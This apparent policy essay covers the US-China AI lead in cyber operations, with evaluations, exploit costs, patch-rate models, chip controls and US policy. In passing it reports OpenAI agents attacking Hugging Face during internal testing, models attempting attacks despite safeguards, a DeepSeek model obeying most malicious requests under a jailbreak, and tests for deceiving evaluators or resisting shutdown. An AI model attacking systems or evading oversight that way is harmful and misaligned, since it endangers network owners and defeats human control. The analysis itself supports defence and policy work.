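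An American agency with early access can find replacements sooner than rivals with weaker models. But for each flaw it finds, the government must choose whether to have it repaired or use it to attack. If the government keeps the flaw secret, American users remain exposed, and a rival may find it once the rival's models improve. The choice is easier when only the rival uses the software, because the flaw does not endanger anyone at home. The best opportunities for attack are therefore probably in software that few American organisations use.

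Just Security points out that Chinese and Russian companies do not get early access to frontier models for defence, so they remain vulnerable unless they buy software from companies that do. They must also assume that the United States, its allies or criminals are already using such models against them.

Patches also create a risk for defenders, because each one gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes, and Mozilla shipped hundreds in a month. A follower that could not have found these flaws on its own may still be able to exploit them on machines whose owners have not updated. So far, writing such exploits takes a strong model. Opus 4.8 wrote a quarter as many Firefox exploits as Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3's failure on the Chrome flaws suggests that it would do even worse. But once Chinese models reach the level Mythos Preview had in April, attackers using them will have a large backlog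 of published patches to work from.

### What states have done with AI

Anthropic disclosed the first well-known case in November 2025. Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations with little human direction. Just Security notes that the hackers used relatively unsophisticated tools and got into only a handful of the targets. They had access to an American model, so they did not need a Chinese one.

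In June 2026, the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that belonged to another Chinese espionage campaign. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the operators used both Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly to adapt exploits and write fraudulent web pages. They took employee data from a government system in Thailand, exposed passwords and code in Afghanistan, and attacked companies in Taiwan. They had only begun to look for targets in the United States. Booz Allen says suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August.

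The most serious allegation came on 4 December, when the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaking into several American government agencies. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* says the targets included sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The hackers used Artex, a tool that uses AI to automate attacks on many organisations in quick succession. A Chinese engineer had released it in the summer to help organisations test their defences.

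The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusation. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* reported that it was unclear how much damage the intruders had done, or whether this was more than the opportunistic probing of earlier years. President Trump dismissed the matter, saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us." Most public reports come from Western companies and officials, so the public knows much less about how American agencies use AI in their own operations.

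Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's are useful to Chinese state hackers for more than their capability. Hackers can run them on their own machines, where no foreign company can watch them or cut them off, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*. A military unit that handles secret material could do the same. The models' safeguards are not much of an obstacle, since Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. China also has plenty of people to operate the models, after a decade of investment in hacker training and competitions.

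### How much the best model matters

Most intrusions do not require a zero-day. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the NCSC found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways. Attackers exploited internet-facing applications, sent fraudulent messages, misused valid accounts or exploited remote access services. Some of these attacks could have used zero-days, but many attacks of these kinds need only a stolen password or an old system.

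The recent wave of AI attacks fits this pattern. The NCSC has seen a marked increase since September, and says none of the flaws involved was new. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attackers combined common tools with cheap open-weight models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. The attacks differed from earlier ones in their speed and persistence, and weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the tools mostly looked for systems open to the internet and tried weak passwords.

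Attackers have exploited only 5 to 6 per cent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security, so most of the flaws defenders repair may never have caused harm. But that share reflects a time when writing an exploit took scarce experts weeks. At $2,000 and a few hours per exploit, attackers could afford to exploit many more flaws. Mythos Preview gained full control of Windows through a flaw that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited.

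Booz Allen argues that the danger comes from the whole system, including the software tools around a model and its freedom to act, so tests of models alone understate what weaker ones can do. Weaker models are also cheaper to use. AISI estimates that one attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

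Repeated attempts can make up for poor reliability. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten. At that rate, ten attempts would give it a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, slightly better than a single attempt by the newer Mythos Preview. But failed attempts on a real network may alert its defenders. And if a model cannot do a necessary step at all, p is zero and more attempts do not help. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy and Kimi K3's on the Chrome flaws look more like this. A weaker model with good tools can therefore do much of the damage that criminals do, but a lead still matters against the well-defended targets that intelligence services care about most.

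Armed forces may be too slow to benefit from a short lead. Their procurement is slow, as Kahl and Mitre describe, and they also have to train people and change how they operate, which can take years. Hackers need much less preparation. Evidence from the Hong Kong servers shows that Chinese operators were using DeepSeek V4 Pro within about two months of CAISI's April evaluation of it, and Artex appeared in attacks within months of its release. Dakota Cary of the Atlantic Council told the New York Times that China's security services are often among the first to use a better hacking tool. Even a lead of a few months can therefore be useful for espionage.

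The American government has not always been so quick. In March 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. A month later, Anthropic announced the most capable hacking model then known, and several agencies were soon working around the ban to test it for defence. Slow adoption generally hurts defenders more than attackers, because an attack needs only one skilled team with a new tool, while defence needs thousands of organisations to install patches. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

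## The argument that the lead is valuable but perishable

When an American company builds a model with a new capability, the United States has that capability to itself only until another country catches up. Many officials, executives and researchers conclude that the country should use its lead while it lasts. Some want to repair vulnerable systems before rivals can attack them. Others want to extend the lead, or to slow AI development and use the time to make it safer.

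### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. With the best models, the United States can do things of security value that its rivals cannot do.
2. Rivals will reach the same level within months.
3. Much of the advantage disappears when they do.
4. The United States should therefore use its lead, prolong it or spend it while it lasts.

To spend the lead is to give some of it up in return for something else, usually time for safety work.

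Some benefits of being first outlast the lead. For example, a flaw that Mozilla fixed with Mythos Preview's help will still be fixed when China has an equally good model. But if the United States leaves a system's flaws unfixed until then, the lead will not have made that system any safer.

The argument's premises are about particular capabilities, but the lead as a whole has lasted so far. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, because American companies have kept releasing better models.

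People who accept the premises draw very different conclusions. To present the case against slowing down, 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump also opposes a slowdown and says that "whoever wins AI wins".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the argument in 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage. He also says every month of lead matters for safety, because two sides in a close race would feel forced to abandon caution.

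Anthropic thinks the lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. In its optimistic scenario, China does not match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the Institute for Progress researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues also want a longer lead, which they say would give the United States more time to manage the risks of AI and more leverage in international negotiations.

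### How long a capability stays exclusive

The forward-looking lag, the time a country has a capability to itself, varies widely. GPT-4 stayed ahead of every Chinese model for 14 months. *How far behind are open models?* reports that DeepSeek's R1 passed a threshold only 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. A government that plans around an average of seven months could therefore have half or twice as much time as it expects.

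The trend on Epoch's index suggested that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, a lag of 11 months. In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. But Z.ai has since had delays with its next model.

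If the first Chinese model with this capability is open-weight, criminals and other governments will get it at the same time as the Chinese state. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Beijing would license such a model or lock it down. If Beijing did either, American defenders would still face Chinese state hackers with the new capability but would have longer to prepare for everyone else. A spy who stole an American model's weights could end the United States' exclusive access much earlier.

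### A model with assumed numbers

A simple calculation shows what different leads are worth to a defender. Suppose that a new model can find a certain kind of flaw, that many systems contain it, and that defenders repair a constant proportion of the remaining systems every month. If the average repair takes τ months, the share of systems they have repaired after t months is:

share repaired = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

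If τ is four months, defenders repair about 22 per cent of the remaining systems each month. The repair times in this table are assumptions, and the percentages only illustrate how the two quantities interact.

| Average repair time | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 13-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 86% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 4 months | 63% | 83% | 96% |
| 12 months | 28% | 44% | 66% |

This calculation uses the forward-looking lag as the lead. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, the backward-looking lag was about five months, while the forecast for matching Mythos Preview was 11 months. With an average repair time of four months, defenders would repair 71 per cent of systems in five months and 94 per cent in 11. A government that used the backward-looking figure would underestimate how much defenders could repair.

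Faster repair can substitute for a longer lead, because the share of systems repaired depends only on the lead divided by the average repair time (t/τ). Halving the repair time therefore has the same effect as doubling the lead. If repairs take two months on average, 86 per cent of systems can be repaired during a four-month lead, slightly more than during a seven-month lead if repairs take four months.

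Each extra month of lead is also worth less than the one before. With a four-month repair time, extending the lead from four months to seven raises the share of systems repaired by about 6.5 percentage points a month. Extending it from seven to 13 adds only about 2.2 points a month, because defenders have already repaired most of the systems by then.

### Repairing systems while the lead lasts

80,000 Hours offers the rule of thumb that whatever worries people about the most powerful American AI today, they should expect from China in about six months. A company or agency can therefore treat each new American model as a warning of what attackers will soon have, and set a deadline for preparing its defenses.

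If defenders wait three months for access to a new model, they have only four months of a seven-month lead left for repairs. Under the four-month repair assumption, they would repair 63 per cent of systems instead of 83 per cent. A government could avoid this loss by giving defenders access before general release. That would cost far less than extending the lead over China by three months.

The simple calculation is too optimistic about organisations that rarely update their systems. Suppose 80 per cent of systems take an average of two months to repair, and the other 20 per cent, such as old equipment in hospitals and water companies, take an average of two years. After seven months, defenders would have repaired 83 per cent. Most of the remaining systems would belong to the slow group, so lengthening the lead to 13 months would raise the total only to 88 per cent.

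If the government instead halved the slow group's repair time to one year, defenders would repair 86 per cent within seven months. That is more than half of what six extra months of lead would achieve. Speeding up repairs would probably also be easier than extending the lead, since the government can pay for new equipment and staff in American hospitals but has much less influence over Chinese developers. Unlike a longer lead, faster repairs would also help against attackers who do not need a frontier model.

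Defenders also have to search for and repair flaws again after each release, because a better model will find flaws that Mythos Preview missed. A country that repairs its systems slowly could still be fixing the flaws one model found when the next model appears. Anthropic's optimistic scenario assumes that American defenders keep up and make it harder for Chinese hackers to get into networks and stay there.

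### Making the lead longer

The main ways to lengthen the lead are to reduce China's access to American chips and to stop its developers from distilling American models. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that both can delay Chinese releases. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), one source said the new limits on rented chips could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

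The two measures affect different stages of development. Kyle Chan told VOA that limits on distillation will have an effect sooner, because developers use other models' output mainly in the later stages of training, when they improve existing models. A shortage of rented chips will hurt the large training runs behind the next generation of models more. If he is right, China could keep releasing modest updates in early 2027 but fall further behind with its flagship models later.

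It is harder to say how many months this adds to the lead. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. Losing that third would raise the ratio of American to Chinese frontier compute by half. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, that would add only about two months to the lead in capability (12 × ln 1.5 / ln 13 ≈ 1.9).

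ChinaTalk's six-month figure is a lead in compute. Compute grows much more slowly than effective compute, which also includes better methods, so lost compute takes longer to replace. If China's stock of chips doubles every year, replacing a lost third of it takes seven months. A six-month lead in compute is therefore plausible, but it should not be added to a six-month lead in capability, because the two measure different things. The two-month figure assumes that developers can spread their work over the chips they have left. But a company like Moonshot may have no other cluster large enough to train its next model, in which case its release could slip by much more than two months.

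Chinese companies also have ways to limit the damage. Mint reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and that middlemen may be able to rent computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan. The smaller developers are more vulnerable because they are unprofitable and must keep producing new models to raise money. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. The recent delays are therefore evidence that the lead can grow in the short term, but much weaker evidence about 2028, when Anthropic hopes to see a lead of one to two years.

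### Spending the lead on safety work

Pacing means slowing the development of frontier models so that safety and security work can keep up. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, partly because AI was beginning to speed up its own development and partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

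Amodei wants to slow AI development without halting it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democracies to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

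Without such an agreement, Amodei argues, the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. If they slow by more, he says in a passage Qian quotes, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and halves its speed, while China continues as before. China catches up after 14 months, during which the United States makes the progress it would otherwise have made in seven. The United States has gained seven months for safety work and used up its whole lead.

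By this reasoning, the present lead is too short to allow the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but a lead of 12 to 24 months could allow it. That helps explain why he combines pacing with tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. The combination would also benefit Anthropic commercially by holding back its Chinese competitors.

The calculation assumes that China keeps up its speed when the United States slows down. Hindustan Times reports that some experts dispute this by comparing China to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and slows down when the boat does. In December, ChinaTalk examined two ways the United States might slow down and concluded that neither was likely to cost it the lead.

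#### Limits on inputs

One way is to limit what companies can put into developing new models, such as computing power or the use of AI for AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives examples. The government could require each company to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety research, so they would gain little by passing off ordinary development as safety work. Alternatively, companies could automate AI research only with models at least nine months old.

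ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose part of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it. Capability rises slowly with compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses proportionally less capability. Chinese developers would also have less to learn from American models.

The table shows both effects. It uses the Institute for Progress's estimates that compute alone would give the United States a 13-month lead and that distillation closes half of it. It again assumes that effective compute grows 13-fold a year. The third column assumes that China progresses as fast as it would have without an American slowdown. The last column assumes that Chinese developers always close half of the gap that compute creates, so they get less help from distillation when American models improve more slowly.

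| Share of development compute given up | Delay to American models | American lead if China keeps its speed | American lead if China closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 50% | 3.2 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 75% | 6.5 months | 0 months | 3.3 months |
| 90% | 10.8 months | China leads by 4.3 months | 1.1 months |

The AI Futures Project's limits on compute would be near the bottom of this table. The project assumes that safety research would also improve capabilities, by about as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. If a company now uses 60 per cent of its compute for development, the limits would cut its effective share to 10 per cent, and American models would arrive about 8.4 months later. The United States would keep a lead of about two months if China always closed half the gap, but would fall about two months behind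 if China kept its speed.

The estimate that distillation closes half the gap is probably too high, so the true result likely falls between the last two columns. The table also assumes that researchers keep finding better methods at the same rate. With fewer experiments they would probably find them more slowly, and American models would arrive later than the table shows. A lead of six or seven months therefore seems long enough for the United States to stay ahead under a moderate limit, but under a severe limit only if China depends heavily on American progress.

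#### Delays before release

American companies could instead keep developing at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities would continue to grow inside the companies. But it thinks American regulation is heading in this direction.

ChinaTalk supposes that China gains about six months of progress by learning from American models. If American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between the two countries may hardly change. ChinaTalk says the real gap might even widen. It estimates that gap at about nine months, which is Epoch's average of seven plus two for the time American companies already keep their best models to themselves.

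Public tests could make the lead look much smaller than it is. A six-month delay in release that did not slow Chinese developers at all would cut the lag between released models from seven months to one, even though the American companies' best unreleased models would still be nine months ahead. Politicians who looked only at public rankings might think the United States was about to lose and demand an end to the testing.

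Delays help only if the companies can protect their unreleased models. Delays could also leave defenders without the best tools for repairs, unless companies give them early access. *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* describes a further risk of an "overhang", in which progress builds up during restraint and then harms a society that has not adapted to it.

Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, by contrast, the public could use a new model before the company could use it for AI research. This would give society time to react, but it would also give Chinese developers a new model to distil. A government worried about distillation would prefer release delays, while one worried about AI systems improving themselves in secret would prefer the nine-month rule.

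#### The price and the timing

Distillation may save China six months, and supporters of a slowdown can count those months only once, either as a longer American lead or as a delay to China during a slowdown. If American companies stop distillation, China falls further behind but also depends less on American releases. Holding a model back then does little to slow Chinese developers, because they could not have learned much from it anyway.

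The value of the lead also depends on when the United States uses it. The AI Futures Project says most of the delay from fixed limits on compute would come while models are still relatively weak. It thinks extra time would be more valuable later, when models are more dangerous but can also do more of the safety research themselves. A government that used up its lead early for fear of losing it could have little left when a slowdown would do the most good. The group admits that slowing down early has one advantage, since competitors could steal or distil only the weaker models that exist at that point.

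In the group's illustrative example, development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes control from humans. Strict risk limits reduce this to about 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. Other researchers would put both figures much lower. Whether someone would give up months of lead to reduce the risk therefore depends on how large they think it is.

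Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, partly because the government might regulate badly. They would first define the level of automated AI research that poses severe risks. If companies crossed that level, the government would encourage them to move resources to safer work or to spreading existing AI.

### If the lead compounds

If leads grow by themselves, the United States has less reason to hurry. Anthropic expects the leader to gain from AI-assisted research and to attract allies, customers and talented researchers. Giving up a month of the lead today could then reduce it by more than a month later, because that month would also have grown, so the United States would do better to keep the lead and let it grow.

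But the measurements do not yet show the lead compounding, and even a growing lead would only delay China in matching any given American capability. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, China still matches the American models of 2028 within a year or two. A hospital that needs two years to replace its equipment would have to start now whether or not the lead grows.

Compounding also strengthens the case for pacing, at least for those who worry about controlling AI. AI speeding up its own development would lengthen the lead, but it is also the process Amodei wants to slow.

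### If adoption matters more than being first

China may not need to catch up with the best models to gain the larger advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China accepts that its models will be one or two years behind while it builds up its chip industry and puts the models it has into factories, robots, drones and missile targeting. By this argument, a slightly worse model in tens of thousands of machines is worth more than a better one that answers questions in a data centre.

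Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who studies Chinese technology policy, questions whether only one country has a lead. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, he points out that some users need a capable model they can run on their own machines without the developer's permission. For them, the best choice may be a Chinese model, an advantage that a ranking by capability alone doesn't measure.

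These objections are strong for manufacturing and much of military logistics, where new equipment takes years to build, but weaker for cyber operations, where small teams adopt new models quickly. A defender facing such a team cannot make up for a missing capability by using an older model more widely. Webster's point also does not show that the American lead is worthless, because an intelligence agency that can break into a well-defended network still has a capability its rivals lack.

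Astral Codex Ten uses the comparison to defend safety rules. It estimates that having ten times as much compute gives the United States a one-to-two-year lead, and says safety rules would shorten that lead too little to matter. That may be true of rules requiring tests and reports, but it isn't true of limits that take away most of a company's development compute.

### How large a lead would be enough

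On a visit to Washington, Qian met several people who said the United States should get further ahead first and would then feel more comfortable about pacing AI development. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Current policies seem to assume that a larger lead is always better. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

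Qian thinks the obstacle is largely psychological, because people fear that China's talent and electricity will suddenly let it catch up. She doubts that either could matter much during a slowdown. China lacks the chips to use extra electricity, and 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. If she is right, policymakers waiting for a lead that feels safe may never get one, even with good measurements.

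In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts. He also asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination when industry, energy, alliances and logistics matter too.

Someone who wants a longer lead can answer Qian by naming a purpose for it. If the purpose is to repair 90 per cent of vulnerable systems and the average repair takes four months, the necessary lead is about 9.2 months (4 × ln 10). If the average is two months, 4.6 months are enough. If the purpose is to allow Amodei's extra year or two without Chinese cooperation, the necessary lead is 12 to 24 months, or less if an American slowdown also slows China. The necessary lead therefore depends much more on what the United States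 wants to do with it than on China's progress.

A numerical target would also be hard to apply. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier that companies are supposed to pace. The AI Futures Project suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index together with private tests, and letting auditors examine unreleased models. Even then, an uncertainty of several months would make it hard to tell a seven-month lead from a nine-month one. But a government could set a target in advance and decide what it would do once the best estimate passed it. This would make it harder to keep raising the target, as Qian mainly fears would happen.

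### Whether racing defeats the purpose

A country that hurries to use or extend its lead may release models it has not tested properly. Anthropic acknowledges that close competition pressures companies to release products sooner and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It proposes a larger lead to relieve the pressure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of this approach, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages others to race when it races to build superintelligence to set an example of safety.

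A longer lead over China would relieve only part of the pressure on American companies, because they also compete with one another, often releasing models only weeks apart. A year's lead over Moonshot gives OpenAI no extra time for testing if Anthropic is right behind it. Amodei's proposal that companies in democratic countries agree on limits would address this competition more directly, though he says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would require government support.

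Which country is ahead still matters, because a slowdown in the United States would achieve much less if developers with weak safeguards took the lead. Anthropic says that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But the figures are old by the standards of the field, and Anthropic chose them to support its case.

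Rivals may also see the effort to extend the lead as a threat. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times interviewed several Chinese commentators, who said that Americans who want to slow AI down and those who refuse both want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it continues. Bauschard asks how Beijing would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

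Anthropic thinks cooperation on safety is most likely when the United States is far ahead, since Beijing would then have more reason to negotiate. It also notes that China began its large programmes to build its own chip industry years before the American controls, so forgoing the controls would not have prevented that rivalry. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that Beijing would accept a growing disadvantage peacefully. China has less reason to join a slowdown if the same proposal would cut off its chips. The more the United States does to lengthen its lead, the more it may have to rely on that lead alone to provide time for safety work.

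## How the competition shapes United States cyber policy

In 2025 the Trump administration treated regulation as a threat to the American lead in AI. Since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it has also worried about what such models can do to American networks. It now asks developers to show it their most capable models before release, and it has set up a body to coordinate fixing software flaws. Almost none of this is compulsory for companies, and there is little public evidence so far that American networks have become harder to attack.

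### From deregulation to cyber risk

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. In June 2025 his administration dropped "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI but kept much the same work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

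Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for CAISI to lead national security assessments of AI models, and for regulators to explore using such evaluations when they apply existing law. It also called for AI tools to defend critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. These were recommendations to federal agencies with no deadlines, and they did not require developers to submit models for assessment.

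The White House's national cyber strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), followed on 6 March 2026. It promises to deter adversaries, cut regulation, modernise federal networks, protect critical infrastructure, stay ahead in new technologies and train more specialists. The administration says it will "swiftly implement AI-enabled cyber tools", but it names no agency to do so and sets no deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that all six aims mirror earlier government policy.

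Mythos Preview came a month later. CSIS mentions reports that a Mythos model could break into the government's most sensitive classified systems within hours, though the public cannot check this. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Matthew Ferren calls the White House's reaction an "about-face" from aggressive deregulation to a more cautious policy. Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who used to write cyber plans for the Defense Department, says officials wanted American companies and agencies to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar models.

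The administration hesitated over how much to demand of AI developers. An early draft of its executive order would have required government review of new models, and a later draft gave agencies 90 days for the review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump abandoned the 90-day version in May. The order he signed on 2 June gives agencies up to 30 days and makes participation voluntary for developers.

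Competition with China is an argument both for testing American models early and against slowing their developers. Trump still gives the second argument more weight. In September, after a series of attacks by AI agents, he cited China to defend his hands-off approach (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*).

### What the June order requires

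The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its main tasks fall on federal agencies:

| Deadline | Who leads | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Defense Department and the Committee on National Security Systems | Give priority to defending military and national security systems |
| 2 July | CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Issue binding directives for civilian federal systems; help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate |
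| 2 July | Treasury | Form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and prioritise repairs |
| 2 July | Office of Management and Budget | Look for existing grant money for AI that detects flaws |
| 1 August | Treasury, National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | Create a classified test of models' cyber skills and a voluntary framework for early access |
| 1 August | Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists |

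The order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It is also unclear who will pay for the tools that states and local authorities are supposed to receive.

Three days later, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI for the security services. It directs the services to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Hospitals and utilities were promised help with access only "where appropriate".

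### How pre-release testing works

CAISI had been testing unreleased models before the order. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. It mainly tests whether models could help with cyber attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model could do if misused. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce.

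By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. But Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN that it has far fewer technical staff and much less compute than the companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

The June order added a separate procedure for cyber skills, with the NSA in the leading role:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
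2. The NSA's director decides, using the classified test and consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners, such as infrastructure companies, that will get the model early.

A developer can decline to take part at any step. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models, so the agencies cannot use it to block a release after a bad test result.

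Officials have other ways to apply pressure. The Commerce Department used export law against two families of Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order. OpenAI reportedly agreed later in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6 until CAISI had cleared it. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, therefore predicts that the scheme will be close to mandatory in practice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

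Testing also has technical limits. CSIS explains that the overall ability of new models grows fairly predictably, but nobody can predict which skills will improve sharply, so a 30-day review that looks for known dangers can miss a new one. The review also begins when a company plans a release, but the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during internal testing. The procedure does not address Chinese open-weight models either.

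A review can delay defenders, because trusted partners get the model only after the government's 30 days. In the earlier example of a seven-month lead and four-month repairs, a 30-day wait lowers the share of systems that defenders fix in time from 83 to 78 per cent. The drop is smaller if agencies test the model while its developer is still preparing it for release.

CSIS supports the 30-day period but wants Congress or the administration to require the review for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The review would test for 10 to 15 dangerous skills and 10 to 15 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving evaluators or resisting shutdown. A compute threshold lets developers know in advance whether the requirement applies to them. But the compute needed for a given level of ability falls quickly, so officials would have to keep lowering the threshold to avoid missing increasingly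 capable models.

The details of the framework are secret. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the document, but did not disclose the tests or when companies would start using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). A ban on sharing would matter to Britain's AISI, which has produced much of the public evidence on American models' cyber skills.

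### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning to company boards and executives. The five countries share intelligence in an alliance known as the Five Eyes. In their statement, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) say they expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They ask organisations to do five things:

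- disconnect systems that do not need to be online and limit access to the rest;
- install patches faster, above all in operational systems that rarely get updates;
- deal with old systems that no longer get support from their makers;
- restrict who can use critical systems and require strong authentication;
- rehearse their response to an attack and assume that some attacks will succeed.

The agencies admit that this advice is not new. They also recommend using AI to find flaws and detect intrusions. They expect the threat to change within months, but they set no deadline for any of the five measures. A water company could probably disconnect a control system from the internet within a few months, but replacing it may take years. The warning is most useful to organisations that cannot repair everything in time, because the agencies advise them to isolate what they cannot fix.

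### Restricting models or equipping defenders

A government that wants to use its lead for defence has to decide how widely to share the best models. Wider access lets more defenders search their own systems for flaws, but it also lets more attackers misuse the models. Staged access is a compromise that gives vetted defenders access first.

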